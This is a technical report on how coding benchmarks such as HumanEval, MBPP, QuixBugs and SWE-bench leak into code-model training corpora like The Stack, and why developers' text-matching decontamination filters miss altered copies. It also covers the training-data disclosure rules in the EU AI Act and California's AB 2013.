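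Whether a search can show that StarCoder2 was trained on a particular file depends on which list of files a researcher searches. Lozhkov and colleagues cut the Java code from 480 GB to 200 GB before training, so a match in the larger corpus doesn't prove that the file was in the training data. They also trained only the largest model on the full training set, and used a smaller set for the other two. The smaller set should be part of the full one, but Jahanshahi and Mockus found that the released lists overlapped by only 26%, and they don't explain why. Searching the list for the particular model would be safer than assuming that the full list covers all three.

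### Which developers publish their training data

For most models, there is no list of training data to search. Zhou and colleagues compiled a table of 35 language models released between May 2020 and April 2024 that shows whether each developer had published the weights (the model's parameters) and the training data.

| Released | Models | Public weights | Public weights and training data |
|---|---|---|---|
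| May 2020 to May 2023 | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| July 2023 to April 2024 | 11 | 9 | 1 |

The one exception in the later period was StarCoder2. It solved 46.3% of HumanEval, compared with 84.1% for GPT-4, whose training data OpenAI has not released. Outsiders could therefore check the training data of only the weaker models. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) reports that as late as January 2025, StarCoder2 and models derived from it were still the best models with both open weights and open data on EvalPlus, a leaderboard that adds stricter tests to HumanEval and MBPP.

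A few developers have since released models with open data. Hugging Face published SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, in July 2025, and its announcement, *SmolLM3* (2025), describes how the team built the model from public datasets. The Swiss AI Initiative followed in September 2025 with Apertus, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters. The European Open Source AI Index (2025) links to some of Apertus's datasets. An updated version, Apertus 1.5, has a training summary dated July 2026.

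Many other developers still publish only the weights. When the French company Mistral AI released its Mistral 3 family in December 2025, it kept the training data secret. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the same index, argued that nobody can properly evaluate a model's performance without documentation of its data. That is a fair objection to scores on older benchmarks, but it goes a little too far as a general claim, because a benchmark written after the model's release can't have been in the training data.

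### How contamination passes from one model to another

Many developers fine-tune existing models rather than train every model from scratch. If the original model has memorised a benchmark solution, the fine-tuned model may still be able to reproduce it, even if the fine-tuning data contains no benchmark solutions.

WizardCoder, PanGu-Coder2 and OctoPack all came from StarCoder in this way. Zhou and colleagues found all 40 QuixBugs programs in StarCoder's training data and concluded that QuixBugs is unsuitable for testing these models as well. A researcher who checked only WizardCoder's fine-tuning data would miss this overlap. Fine-tuning might weaken a model's memorization of a particular solution, so the overlap could affect the fine-tuned model's score less than StarCoder's.

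Models can also share contaminated data without sharing parameters. CodeShell's developers reused StarCoder's training data, so the same benchmark items were available to their model. Zhou and colleagues extend their findings to DeepSeek-Coder, but the evidence for it is weaker. DeepSeek-Coder's developers applied similar filtering rules to a more recent collection of GitHub code, so the two corpora may contain different files.

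Fine-tuning can contaminate a model that started out clean. Developers often fine-tune on exercises and solutions written by a stronger model, which may have memorised benchmark items and reproduced them. To rule out contamination, a researcher would need the training data of every model in the chain, including any that generated data for the others, which is impossible if even one dataset is undisclosed.

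### What the law requires developers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the Act, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The Commission wants developers to list their main data collections, and calls the template a "common minimal baseline".

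Developers have to publish the summary by the time they put a model on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If further training on new data changes the summary, they must update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

Under the template, developers who scraped data from the web themselves should list the 10% of domain names they used most heavily. A crawl of 200 million repositories could therefore appear as the single entry "github.com". The entry would show that the developer used code from GitHub, but not which projects or versions.

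An outsider might want to know whether a model's training data contained the corrected code for the SWE-bench item about the "Other Parameters" heading in Sphinx. Hugging Face states in its published summary for SmolLM3 that the model used only public datasets, with no user data or other private data, so the outsider could download those datasets and search for the fix. The summary alone doesn't show whether the fix is there, and Hugging Face leaves the details of processing to the people who made each dataset.

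Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Ministral 3 3B, a small model in the Mistral 3 family, is much less helpful for this purpose. It lists an earlier model, Mistral Small 3.1, under "model dependencies", which usefully alerts the outsider to possible inherited contamination. But Mistral hasn't released the training data for the Mistral 3 family, so the outsider can't search it for the Sphinx fix.

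The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the published summaries for transparency and usefulness. On AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* page, Microsoft's summary for its Phi-4 model has a D and an F, and DeepSeek's has two D+ grades. Sixteen other summaries were awaiting evaluation, including the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. AIAL considers the Apertus summary an example for others to follow. A good grade shows that a summary is clear and complete by the template's standards, which don't require a list of individual files.

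California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems must post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the types of data and whether they used synthetic data. They may give the number of data points as a range. Like the EU template, the law doesn't require them to release the data or identify individual files, so an outsider couldn't use the summary to look up the Sphinx fix.

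AB 2013 does require developers to state when they collected the data, which can rule out some kinds of contamination. If collection ended before October 2023, when SWE-bench came out, the data can't include a copy of the published benchmark. It could still include the Sphinx fix, which was in the project's own repository before then.

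## How benchmark items get into the corpora

Corpus builders often collect benchmark items unintentionally, because the repositories they copy contain them. Someone may have uploaded a copy of the benchmark, for instance, or the benchmark's builders may have used a project that is also in the corpus. Zhou and colleagues confirmed 1,950 matches between StarCoder's training data and the 83 benchmarks they studied, and looked up which repositories the matching files came from.

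### Copies of a benchmark

In the simplest case, the corpus contains a copy of the benchmark under another user's name. StarCoder's training data included a repository called PatrickShaw/QuixBugs, and Zhou and colleagues traced 92 matches to it across all the benchmarks. The original QuixBugs repository, by Lin and colleagues, has the faulty Python programs in one folder and the corrected ones in another, called `correct_python_programs`, with the tests nearby. A full copy would put each bug, its fix and the tests in the training data. Zhou and colleagues confirmed 84 matches for the 40 programs in QuixBugs, about two each, probably because the repository has two versions of every program.

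### Shared source projects

Many benchmark builders take their material from open-source projects, and corpus builders usually copy the same projects. BugsInPy, for example, contains 493 real bugs from 17 Python projects. Zhou and colleagues found code from six of these projects in StarCoder's training data.

Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, used the search tool "Am I in The Stack?" to check whether The Stack contained the source repositories of five bug benchmarks. Version 1.0 of The Stack contained 80% of the repositories behind Defects4J, a collection of Java faults, and 83% of those behind SWE-bench Lite, a 300-item subset of SWE-bench. The researchers note that some of the repository snapshots may predate the fixes.

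These figures are approximate. For a benchmark of C++ bugs, the share rose from 61% in version 2.0 to 65% in version 2.1, which shouldn't be possible if version 2.1 only removed the code of developers who had opted out. The tool also found only 65% of the BugsInPy repositories in version 2, while *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) found all 17. Perhaps the tool misses projects that have changed their name or owner.

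The repository cragkhit/elasticsearch accounted for 509 matches, just over a quarter of the total and more than any other source. Almost all of these involved BigCloneBench, which tests whether a model can recognise that two pieces of code do the same job. The benchmark's code came from a collection of 25,000 Java projects. Zhou and colleagues think this collection probably included Elasticsearch, a search engine written in Java, but they couldn't check because the download link had expired.

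I doubt<br>that explanation is complete.

One project out of 25,000 may have supplied 504 of the 912 samples that the study examined. The repository may instead have contained a set of files from BigCloneBench, which would make it another copy of a benchmark, under a name that no one would recognise as a benchmark's. The second-largest source, sgholamian/log-aware-clone-detection, also looks like a research project. It had 229 matches, close to the 234 that the study confirmed for LogBench, a benchmark on writing log messages.

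### Solutions to practice problems

Many users of LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, post their solutions on GitHub. When Zhou and colleagues traced the matches for APPS, a benchmark of contest and practice problems, they found 36 repositories with "leetcode" in their names. One of them, khushi-411/LeetCode, accounted for 17 matches across all the benchmarks. A study guide called Data-Structures-Algorithms-Handbook accounted for 37.

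The people who posted these solutions didn't need to know that APPS existed. Several of them may have solved the same problem in much the same way, so one benchmark item can have many matches. The study confirmed 193 matches for 108 APPS problems. It also confirmed 92 matches for 38 of the Python debugging tasks in CodeEditorBench, which also draws on LeetCode.

### Issues and pull requests

Zhou and colleagues attribute SWE-bench's matches to GitHub issues, which they say were in StarCoder's training data. However, they searched only the Python, Java and C/C++ files, so the matches they found for 220 SWE-bench items probably came from the projects' source code. They found only 221 matches in total, about one per item, as one would expect if the corpus held a single copy of each project's file.

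SWE-bench items can still get into training data through issues and pull requests, because some developers collect these deliberately. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) trained a model on GitHub pull requests, with records that could include the linked issue, the names of the changed files, and the changes themselves. SWE-bench is built from the same kinds of data, so *daVinci-Dev* took steps to remove samples related to SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of 500 items. Without such a step, a model could see a benchmark problem together with its solution during training.

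There is some evidence that models have seen this material. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) revealed each SWE-bench Verified issue to a model piece by piece, before giving it access to the project's code. Every model tested could recall details of the patch or the tests for more than 18% of the items. This doesn't show whether the models learned the details from pull requests, source files or a copy of the benchmark.

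### Snapshots taken after a fix

A corpus can contain the answer to a SWE-bench problem even if it includes no issues, no pull requests and no copy of the benchmark, because programmers normally leave a fix in place after they merge it. If they merge the fix at time $t_{fix}$ and replace that code at $t_{replace}$, a snapshot from time t contains the fix when:

$$t_{fix} \leq t < t_{replace}$$

One SWE-bench Verified item comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The fix changes a single value in one line, from `1` to `right`. Wu and colleagues found that the corrected line was still present, unchanged, in the project's last snapshot before The Stack v2's cutoff in September 2023. A model trained on such a file has been exposed to the answer, even though nothing in the file marks the line as a fix.

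Public code corpora appear to commonly include fixes for benchmark items. Wu and colleagues found the fixes for 78.9% of SWE-bench Verified items in The Stack v2. For 3.2% of the items, the fix was in the corpus but no longer in the project's own latest snapshot, which they attribute to forks and other outdated copies. Such copies can preserve a fix that the original project has since replaced. The share of such items was about 10% to 12% in the three Java benchmarks they examined.

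Lee, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *The GitHub Recent Bugs Dataset for Evaluating LLM-based Debugging Applications*, noticed the same effect in Defects4J, an older benchmark. They searched StarCoder's training data for the benchmark's faulty functions. Some matched before and after the bug but not at the bug itself, which suggests that the corpus contained the corrected version. They also found close matches for 35% of the tests that reveal the bugs. Programmers often add such a test along with the fix, so a later snapshot may contain both the answer and the test used to check it.

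A model can be trained on a benchmark's answers before the benchmark exists. Ramos and colleagues found that a version of CodeGen trained only on data up to 2022 could predict the corrected files in SWE-bench Lite unusually well. Some of the fixes date from 2017, although the benchmark came out in 2023. This suggests that the training data included some of the fixes, but a corrected file is usually almost identical to the faulty one, so the data may have included the project's code without the fix.

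Choosing recent bugs for a benchmark helps only until someone builds a newer corpus. Lee and colleagues collected 76 Java bugs fixed after September 2021 and found no close matches in StarCoder's training data for the tests they checked. They finished collecting the bugs by September 2023, nearly two years before the crawl for version 3 of The Stack ended. Version 3 could therefore include any of the fixes that were still in the code when it was crawled.

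### Translations and derived datasets

Researchers often translate, extend or select from existing benchmarks, and each new version gives the items another way to spread. For instance, *humaneval-x* includes a JavaScript version of HumanEval in an uncompressed text file. Zhou and colleagues found no matches in StarCoder's data for the Java and C++ translations they checked. This offers limited reassurance, because the translations came out in the second half of 2022, after BigCode had finished collecting version 1 of The Stack.

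People also repost exact copies of benchmark items. On Hugging Face's *mbpp* page, one user's copy of MBPP duplicates another user's copy. Ciro Santilli has posted HumanEval problems as ordinary text on a personal website. A crawl of GitHub would miss these copies, but a general web crawl might include them. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that this copying happens so quickly that developers can't reliably keep new benchmarks out of their training data. Even publishing a cleaned benchmark creates new copies, as with LessLeak-Bench, which republishes the items for which Zhou and colleagues found no leak.

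Benchmark problems can also turn up in fine-tuning datasets. In preparation for training a model, *ReMaRL* (2026) checked part of KodCode, a collection of programming problems with tests. It found a near-duplicate of HumanEval problem 117 with a different solution, so a search for HumanEval's own solution could have missed it. The paper set aside 156 problems in all, but stresses that these include uncertain matches and common beginners' exercises.

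### Three benchmarks under the rules of version 3

The benchmark files that should be in version 3 of The Stack can be deduced from Hugging Face's published rules for it. These deductions are not based on observing the corpus itself.

HumanEval's repository has the permissive MIT licence. It is not a fork, so the crawler would download it however many stars it has. OpenAI stores the 164 problems in one compressed file, `HumanEval.jsonl.gz`. An old metadata file, which albertvillanova removed in *Convert dataset to Parquet*, lists the compressed file's size as 44,877 bytes, far below the 5 MB limit.

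However, the compression should keep the problems out. The crawler treats any file that contains a null byte (a byte with the value zero) as binary and drops it. A gzip file ends with its unpacked size as a four-byte number, and if that size is under 16 MB, at least one of the four bytes is zero. HumanEval is only about 0.2 MB unpacked, so the crawler should drop the file, and the full corpus from Hugging Face should list only its path. The repository's evaluation code should pass this filter, as should the short example problem mentioned on OpenAI's *human-eval* page.

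If someone unpacks the file and uploads it to GitHub, the unpacked copy can pass the filters. It has one problem per line, so its 164 lines are well within the 512-line limit for JSON. The lines average more than 1,000 characters, which would be far too long for ordinary code, but Hugging Face exempts JSON from the line-length rule. The file is mostly English and Python, so it has enough letters to pass the alphabetic test. It could still be left out because the training set limits the total amount of JSON.

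Google's researchers published MBPP as an uncompressed text file, `mbpp.jsonl`, in Google's main research repository. Hugging Face's loading script takes it from there and gives its licence as CC BY 4.0, which allows reuse with attribution and should count as permissive, so the file should be in the full corpus. But it has 974 lines, one for each problem, so the 512-line limit should keep it out of the training set. A developer who starts from the full corpus and writes new filters would have to remove MBPP separately.

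QuixBugs is the most exposed of the three because its programs are ordinary source files. The crawler probably drops the compiled Java files as binary but keeps the source code. The README doesn't mention a licence, but version 3 accepts files with a permissive licence or none.

| | HumanEval, as published | HumanEval, unpacked | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | One gzip file | One JSON file, 164 lines | One JSON file, 974 lines | Python and Java source files |
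| Contents in the full corpus? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contents in the training set? | No | Probably, if within the JSON limit | No | Yes, after near-duplicate removal |

Near-duplicate removal could have an odd effect on QuixBugs. Suppose a faulty program and its corrected version each have N distinct 5-grams and differ in one word. That word appears in five of the 5-grams, so the similarity of the two files is:

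$$\frac{N-5}{N+5}$$

This reaches the threshold of 0.7 when N is at least 29, so even a very short program can meet it. The two files would then probably be in the same cluster, and the training set would keep only one. They come from the same repository, so they tie on stars, forks and creation date, and normally on licence. The published rules don't determine whether the buggy or the fixed version is kept.

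### Why benchmarks tend to stay in

Benchmark builders need permission to redistribute other people's code, so they look for projects with permissive licences. Lee and colleagues point out that the same licences make these projects prime material for training. A restrictive licence would keep the original repository out of version 3, but not necessarily every copy. If someone copies the files but not the licence into another project, the pipeline may find no licence and accept them.

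Popularity also makes benchmark items more likely to get into the corpora. SWE-bench uses popular projects, whose code other programmers are more likely to copy. Some benchmarks are popular themselves. In 2024, Ramos and colleagues counted 1,954 GitHub stars for SWE-bench and 736 for Defects4J. In version 3, stars help decide which near-duplicate the training set keeps. For a well-known benchmark or project, that is likely to be the official version, which is usually the most complete and up to date.

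Removing near-duplicates helps, because a model is less likely to memorise text that it sees only once. But copies with small changes can survive. Suppose two people post the same 50-word solution with three words changed, none of them close together or near either end. If no n-gram repeats, each version has 46 5-grams, and the changes affect 15 of them, so the similarity is 31/61, or 0.51. BigCode's method would keep both files. Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of consecutive words instead, which gives 43/55, or 0.78, enough to flag both as possible matches. This may be one reason they found several matches for some items in data from which BigCode had already removed near-duplicates.

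Even when deduplication leaves only the most popular copy of a benchmark item in the training set, that copy's owner can't remove the item by opting out, because deduplication then keeps the next most popular copy.

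## How developers filter benchmark items out, and what gets through

Before training a model, many developers search the training data for benchmark items and delete any matches. This step is called decontamination. Developers must decide which benchmarks to search for and how closely a file has to resemble an item to count as a match. Most compare only the text, which is fast enough for a whole code corpus but misses many altered copies.

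A small example shows how the filters differ. Suppose a benchmark's reference solution is this Python function, which reverses the digits of a number:

```python
def reverse(num):
    result = 0
    while num > 0:
        result = result * 10 + num % 10
        num = num // 10
    return result
```

### Searching for the exact text

The most lenient filters remove only exact copies. In *StarCoder*, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) deleted every file that contained a docstring or solution from HumanEval or MBPP, or a docstring from APPS. They also deleted files containing questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, or prompts from DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data science problems. Python had the most matches, with 558 of about 13 million files removed.

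This filter would delete any file that contains the function above character for character, however long the file is. It would keep a file that has `result*10+num%10` without the spaces. For StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues ignored whitespace when comparing texts, which makes those two versions identical. But if a programmer renames the function `rev`, both filters miss the copy unless the file also contains the problem's docstring.

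File formats can cause misses too. A JSON file stores each line break as the two characters `\n`, so a filter that compares raw text can't match a multi-line docstring or solution. An unpacked copy of HumanEval is a JSON file, and most of its docstrings span several lines. The filter might still delete the file, because matching a single one-line solution is enough.

Lozhkov and colleagues applied their filter to only some of StarCoder2's training data. The table shows which sources they filtered, with the amounts for the largest model.

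| Source | Tokens (billions) | Filtered for benchmark items? |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 775.5 | Yes |
| Notebooks | 32.7 | Yes |
| Pull requests | 19.5 | Yes |
| OpenWebMath (mathematical web pages) | 14.4 | Yes |
| GitHub issues | 11.1 | Yes |
| Stack Overflow | 10.3 | Yes |
| Scientific papers | 30.3 | No |
| Wikipedia | 6.1 | No |
| Small maths and coding datasets | 5.8 | No |
| Documentation | 1.6 | No |
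| Code paired with its compiled form | 6.0 | Not stated |

The unfiltered sources make up only about 5% of the tokens, but some are likely to contain benchmark problems. The documentation includes tutorials and 3,541 free programming books. The small datasets include the 5,000 training problems from APPS, with one solution each, and more than 13,000 examples from a similar collection called Code Contest. Training on a benchmark's training set is normal practice, but it means that StarCoder2 was trained on problems very like those in the APPS test set.

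The last row is harder to judge. Lozhkov and colleagues made this dataset by compiling about 4 million programs, all accepted solutions to programming problems. They don't say whether they checked these for benchmark items.

### Searching for shared runs of words

Many developers now search for n-grams instead and delete any training file that shares even one with the benchmark. This catches partial copies, so changing one word usually isn't enough to hide a copy. A smaller n makes the filter stricter.

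*MiST* (2026), a project to train models for cybersecurity, removed any training sample that shared even one 13-gram with a benchmark's questions or reference answers, ignoring differences in punctuation, spacing and capital letters. OpenAI had also used 13-grams for GPT-3. *Seed-Coder* (2025), a report on a family of code models from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes a 10-gram rule that covered HumanEval, MBPP and at least five other benchmarks.

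The `reverse` function has 18 words, not counting punctuation: def, reverse, num, result, 0, while, num, 0, and so on. Renaming the function leaves the last 16 words intact, so both n-gram filters find the copy. If the programmer also shortens `num = num // 10` to `num //= 10`, which does the same thing, the longest unchanged run is 12 words. The 10-gram filter still finds the copy, but the 13-gram filter misses it.

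| Change to the copied function | Exact text | Exact text without whitespace | 13-gram | 10-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Spaces around operators removed | Missed | Found | Found | Found |
| Function renamed | Missed | Missed | Found | Found |
| Function renamed and `num //= 10` used | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |
| `num` renamed `n` throughout | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

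In a passage of W words, the smallest number of changed words that can break up every n-gram is:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{W}{n} \right\rfloor$$

By this count, a 50-word solution needs three evenly spread changes to get past a 13-gram filter and five to get past a 10-gram filter. Few people would make such changes to ordinary prose by accident, but in code, renaming one variable can be enough because the name recurs. In `reverse`, the variable `num` appears five times, and renaming it leaves no unchanged run longer than four words.

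The results also depend on what the filter counts as a word. If it treats brackets and operators as separate tokens, the 12-word run in the fourth row becomes 22 tokens, and a 13-gram filter finds the copy. A 13-gram rule that counts symbols can therefore be stricter than a 10-gram rule that ignores them. Developers often report little more than the value of n, which is not enough to judge how strict a filter is.

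Short solutions are a problem for any n-gram filter. The solution to HumanEval's `incr_list` problem, `return [i + 1 for i in l]`, has only seven words if punctuation doesn't count, so it contains no 10-grams. A developer can add a special rule for short items or also search for the problem statement, but neither helps much if a file contains only the solution. Ignoring this line may be acceptable, though, because so many programmers write it independently.

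### How strict filters delete ordinary code

Stricter filters delete more files that have nothing to do with a benchmark. *CIDR* (Savenkov, 2026), which describes a collection of the same name containing private code that companies contributed for research, gives unusually detailed figures. Before training a small model on part of the collection, Savenkov removed every file that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a benchmark solution. The benchmarks included HumanEval and MBPP in Python, along with MultiPL-E's translations of them into several other programming languages.

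The filter removed 907 of 404,720 files, or 0.22%. That share is about 50 times what StarCoder's filter removed from its Python files, though the two studies covered different languages and benchmarks.

| Benchmark solutions matched | Files removed |
|---|---|
| MBPP, translated | 697 |
| HumanEval, translated | 153 |
| HumanEval in Python | 31 |
| MBPP in Python | 26 |

The matches were concentrated in ten benchmark tasks. One task accounted for 380 of the files, because its PHP solution used a common way of splitting a list. It's very unlikely that hundreds of programmers at private companies had copied a PHP translation of an MBPP solution. Savenkov also concluded that most of the matches were probably not copied, but removed them anyway to be safe.

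Removing 0.22% of the files loses little training data, and a model can still learn the list technique from files that write it slightly differently. But the number of removed files doesn't reliably measure contamination. A developer who reports removing 907 contaminated files may have removed only a handful of real copies. The rule also compared files only with solutions, so it would have missed a file containing a problem statement and a different solution.

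Some developers make exceptions for common code. *Learning on the Job* (2025), a paper on training models by trial and error, kept any coding item that matched several different tasks from the same benchmark, on the assumption that the shared text was a template. This exception probably wouldn't have applied to the 380 PHP files, because Savenkov attributes them to a single task. It would also be risky for a corpus of whole files, because it would keep a file containing the entire benchmark, which matches every task. The paper's filter was used on individual practice problems, which are less likely to contain a whole benchmark.

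### Copies that text filters miss

Translating a solution into another programming language often hides it from filters. In JavaScript, the `incr_list` solution might be `return l.map(x => x + 1)`, which has almost nothing in common with the Python line. But a JavaScript version of `reverse` that keeps the same names and arithmetic may share 11 consecutive words with the original. Savenkov's approach of adding known translations to the search list is sensible, but it finds only files that resemble those translations.

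Problem statements are even easier to disguise. One MBPP problem is to check whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. Someone could instead ask whether doubling the reversed number and subtracting one gives the original. The task is the same, but the two wordings have no five-word sequence in common. If the accompanying solution converts the number to text and reverses that, an n-gram filter has nothing to match in the code either.

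*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) treats rewordings and translations like these as contamination and examines how they affect scores. It also reviews the filters that seven major developers have disclosed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Every method a developer named compared only the text, using n-grams of 10 to 20 words. Google mentioned a filter based on meaning for Gemini 2.5 but gave no details. Reports on newer models often didn't mention filtering or referred readers to older reports.

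The review includes the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data for its OLMo models. Open data lets other researchers search it and find benchmark items the developer missed, but it doesn't mean the developer's filter is better.

*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) says n-grams are popular because they are simple and fast. It describes filters that also check the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that two texts have in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the copy of `reverse` with `num` renamed, 13 of the 18 words are still in order, so this measure would show a strong resemblance. However, it can't help if the filter calculates it only for files that already share an n-gram. The filter in *Learning on the Job* has the same limitation. It can flag two texts that are 75% similar overall, but it only compares texts that share a run of 12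 words.

*State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), which introduces the model Mify-Coder, reports an n-gram filter that found rewritten items as well as exact copies. The developers tuned it until it reached perfect recall, meaning it found every contaminated item in their test. The reliability of this result depends on the test examples. The filter may well find light rewrites that keep a few of the original phrases, but no n-gram filter can find a rewrite that shares no n-gram with the original.

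Developers have used language models to compare problems by meaning and remove paraphrased ones from training sets, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). The survey's claim that this ensures "a truly clean dataset" is too optimistic, because the model can make mistakes and there is no clear line between a paraphrase and a merely similar exercise. This approach would also take a lot of compute for a large corpus. StarCoder2's largest model was trained on 56 million Python files, so checking each of them against the 164 HumanEval problems would take about 9 billion comparisons. Developers can reduce this number by first picking out likely matches with a search that uses less compute, but they then depend on that search to find the paraphrases.

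### Filtering code written by other models

Rewording is especially likely when a language model writes the training data. For *Magicoder*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) took fragments of 1 to 15 lines from StarCoder's filtered training data and had a stronger model write a new problem and solution inspired by each one. They then applied StarCoder's filter to the results, and it removed only nine more samples. They concluded that their method was unlikely to have added contamination beyond what was already in the fragments.

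The nine matches are weak evidence for this. The stronger model had probably been trained on HumanEval, and if it reproduced a problem with different wording, StarCoder's filter would miss it.

In a more informative check, Wei and colleagues matched each of their 75,000 samples with the most similar HumanEval problem, using a measure that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. The average similarity was lower than for two other model-generated datasets, which makes it less likely that the method mainly produces imitations of HumanEval. But a low average doesn't rule out a few very close matches, and 50 of them, each to a different problem, would affect almost a third of HumanEval.

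### Benchmarks that are not on the list

Even a perfect matching rule finds only the benchmarks that a developer searches for. StarCoder's list had five benchmarks. It left out ODEX, a benchmark of Python tasks on which Li and colleagues also reported scores, and QuixBugs, which had been public since 2017. This explains how Zhou and colleagues could find all 40 QuixBugs programs in data that the developers had already filtered.

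Lozhkov and colleagues filtered StarCoder2's training data against the same five benchmarks in 2024. By then SWE-bench had been out for several months, and the new training data included pull requests, which SWE-bench is built from. The filter checked those pull requests for HumanEval solutions but not for SWE-bench fixes.

ByteDance's training data for Seed-Coder included 74 million commits from 140,000 repositories with at least 100 stars. For each commit, ByteDance gave the model the commit message and parts of the project, and trained it to predict which files would change and how. The task in SWE-bench is similar, and its projects are popular enough that they should easily qualify for the collection. The Seed-Coder report lists seven benchmarks that the filter covered, followed by "etc.", but doesn't name SWE-bench.

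Adding SWE-bench to the list wouldn't fully solve the problem. A one-line fix, like the one in Astropy that replaced `1` with `right`, can be too short to contain a 10-gram. A developer could include the unchanged lines around the fix, but those lines are also in the faulty version, so the filter would delete both versions. Leaving out the benchmark's source projects is simpler, but this would lose some of the best Python code on GitHub, and developers would still have to search separately for copies in other projects.

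Sometimes a developer wants to train on part of a benchmark. ByteDance's filter covered LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, but the company also used LiveCodeBench problems from before August 2024 to train its reasoning model. Filtering out the whole benchmark would have removed those problems, so ByteDance must have made an exception for them. This is reasonable if the reported scores come only from later problems, but a model whose training data was "filtered for LiveCodeBench" may still have trained on some of it.

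Developers can't filter a corpus for a benchmark that doesn't exist yet, even if the corpus already contains some of its answers. Researchers who reuse an old corpus can filter it again before training. If a model has already been trained, the developer would have to retrain it or leave the affected items out of the score.

Published corpora stay in use for years. Wei and colleagues chose StarCoder's data partly because BigCode had already removed benchmark items from it. That reasoning was sound for HumanEval and MBPP, but the filtering doesn't protect any benchmark outside the five BigCode originally filtered for.

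### What this means for users of The Stack v3

Hugging Face's documentation for version 3 of The Stack doesn't mention removing benchmark items. The company may have run a benchmark filter anyway, but users have no reason to assume so. Version 3 follows much of version 2's method, and the source code used to train StarCoder2 did go through such a filter, so a user could easily think version 3 had too.

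Hugging Face warns users of the full corpus that they are responsible for removing personal data from anything they build with it. There is no similar warning about benchmarks, but removing benchmark items is also left to users. This makes sense because any fixed list of benchmarks would soon be out of date, and researchers who study contamination need a corpus that still contains the items. But a developer who assumes the training set is ready to use may not filter them out at all.

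A basic filter takes little compute compared with training. In *MiST*, 27,201 pieces of benchmark text produced about 467,000 distinct 13-grams. Their hashes, at eight bytes each, would take up less than 4 MB, so a program could hold them in memory and check the corpus in a single pass. Developers who train on version 3 may still choose different benchmarks and matching rules for their filters, so two models trained on it could have seen different benchmark items.

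Users can also find some altered copies with the full corpus. Hugging Face gives the cluster number of nearly every file, so when a filter finds a benchmark solution in one file, a user can also remove that file's near-duplicates. Some of them may contain the same solution with a variable renamed, which the filter would have missed. This works only when the files as a whole are similar.

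## Searching an open corpus for benchmark items

When developers publish their training data, other researchers can search it for benchmark items that the developers' own filters missed. In the Python files used to train the StarCoder models, Zhou and colleagues found 1.8% of HumanEval and 0.4% of MBPP, while Riddell and colleagues found 18.9% and 20.8%. Most of the gap comes from differences in how the teams compared texts and what they counted as a match.

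### Two searches of the same files

Zhou and colleagues compared about 109,000 whole benchmark items with 46 million whole training files in Python, Java, C and C++, for a total of 1.7 trillion pairs. MinHash flagged about 6,700 pairs, or one in 250 million, as having a Jaccard similarity above 0.7, calculated over two-word sequences. Annotators confirmed 29% of the flagged pairs.

Riddell and colleagues slid a window the length of the reference solution along each file. At each position they counted the single-character changes needed to turn the text in the window into the solution, and converted the count into a similarity score out of 100. For each solution they kept the 500 most similar stretches of text and compared them again with Dolos, a tool for detecting plagiarism in students' programs. Dolos compares the grammatical structure of two programs, so renaming a variable doesn't affect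 its score. Riddell and colleagues took the higher of the two scores and counted a solution as seen only if that score was 100.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Riddell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts compared | Whole items with whole files | Reference solutions with stretches of equal length |
| Test for a match | Similarity above 0.7, then human judgement | Score of 100 for text or structure |
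| HumanEval | 3 of 164 (1.8%) | 31 of 164 (18.9%) |
| MBPP | 4 of 974 (0.4%) | 104 of 500 (20.8%) |

Riddell and colleagues used only the 500 problems in MBPP's test set, but this explains little of the gap. Even if all four matches that Zhou and colleagues found were in the test set, they would be only 0.8% of it.

The human labelling doesn't explain the gap either. MinHash flagged only three pairs for HumanEval and four for MBPP. The annotators accepted all seven and never saw any copies that MinHash missed.

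### How a long file hides a short function

Comparing whole files misses short solutions inside long programs, as it does in near-duplicate removal. A pasted solution must make up at least 70% of the file's distinct word pairs to reach the 0.7 threshold.

Most Python files are much longer than a benchmark solution. Riddell and colleagues searched 60.4 GB of Python, and Zhou and colleagues reported 12 million Python files, an average of about 5,000 characters per file. The five-line MBPP solution for checking whether all the numbers in a list are different has about 100 characters.

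Short functions are also sensitive to small edits, even when the file contains nothing else. The `reverse` function from the previous section, for example, has only 15 distinct word pairs.

| Copy of `reverse` | Word pairs shared | Similarity | Flagged at 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, alone in a file | 15 of 15 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Function renamed `rev`, alone in a file | 13 of 17 | 0.76 | Yes |
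| `num` renamed `n`, alone in a file | 8 of 22 | 0.36 | No |
| Unchanged, in a file with 600 word pairs | 15 of 600 | 0.025 | No |

Riddell and colleagues' method should find all four copies, because the window ignores the rest of the file and Dolos ignores the names.

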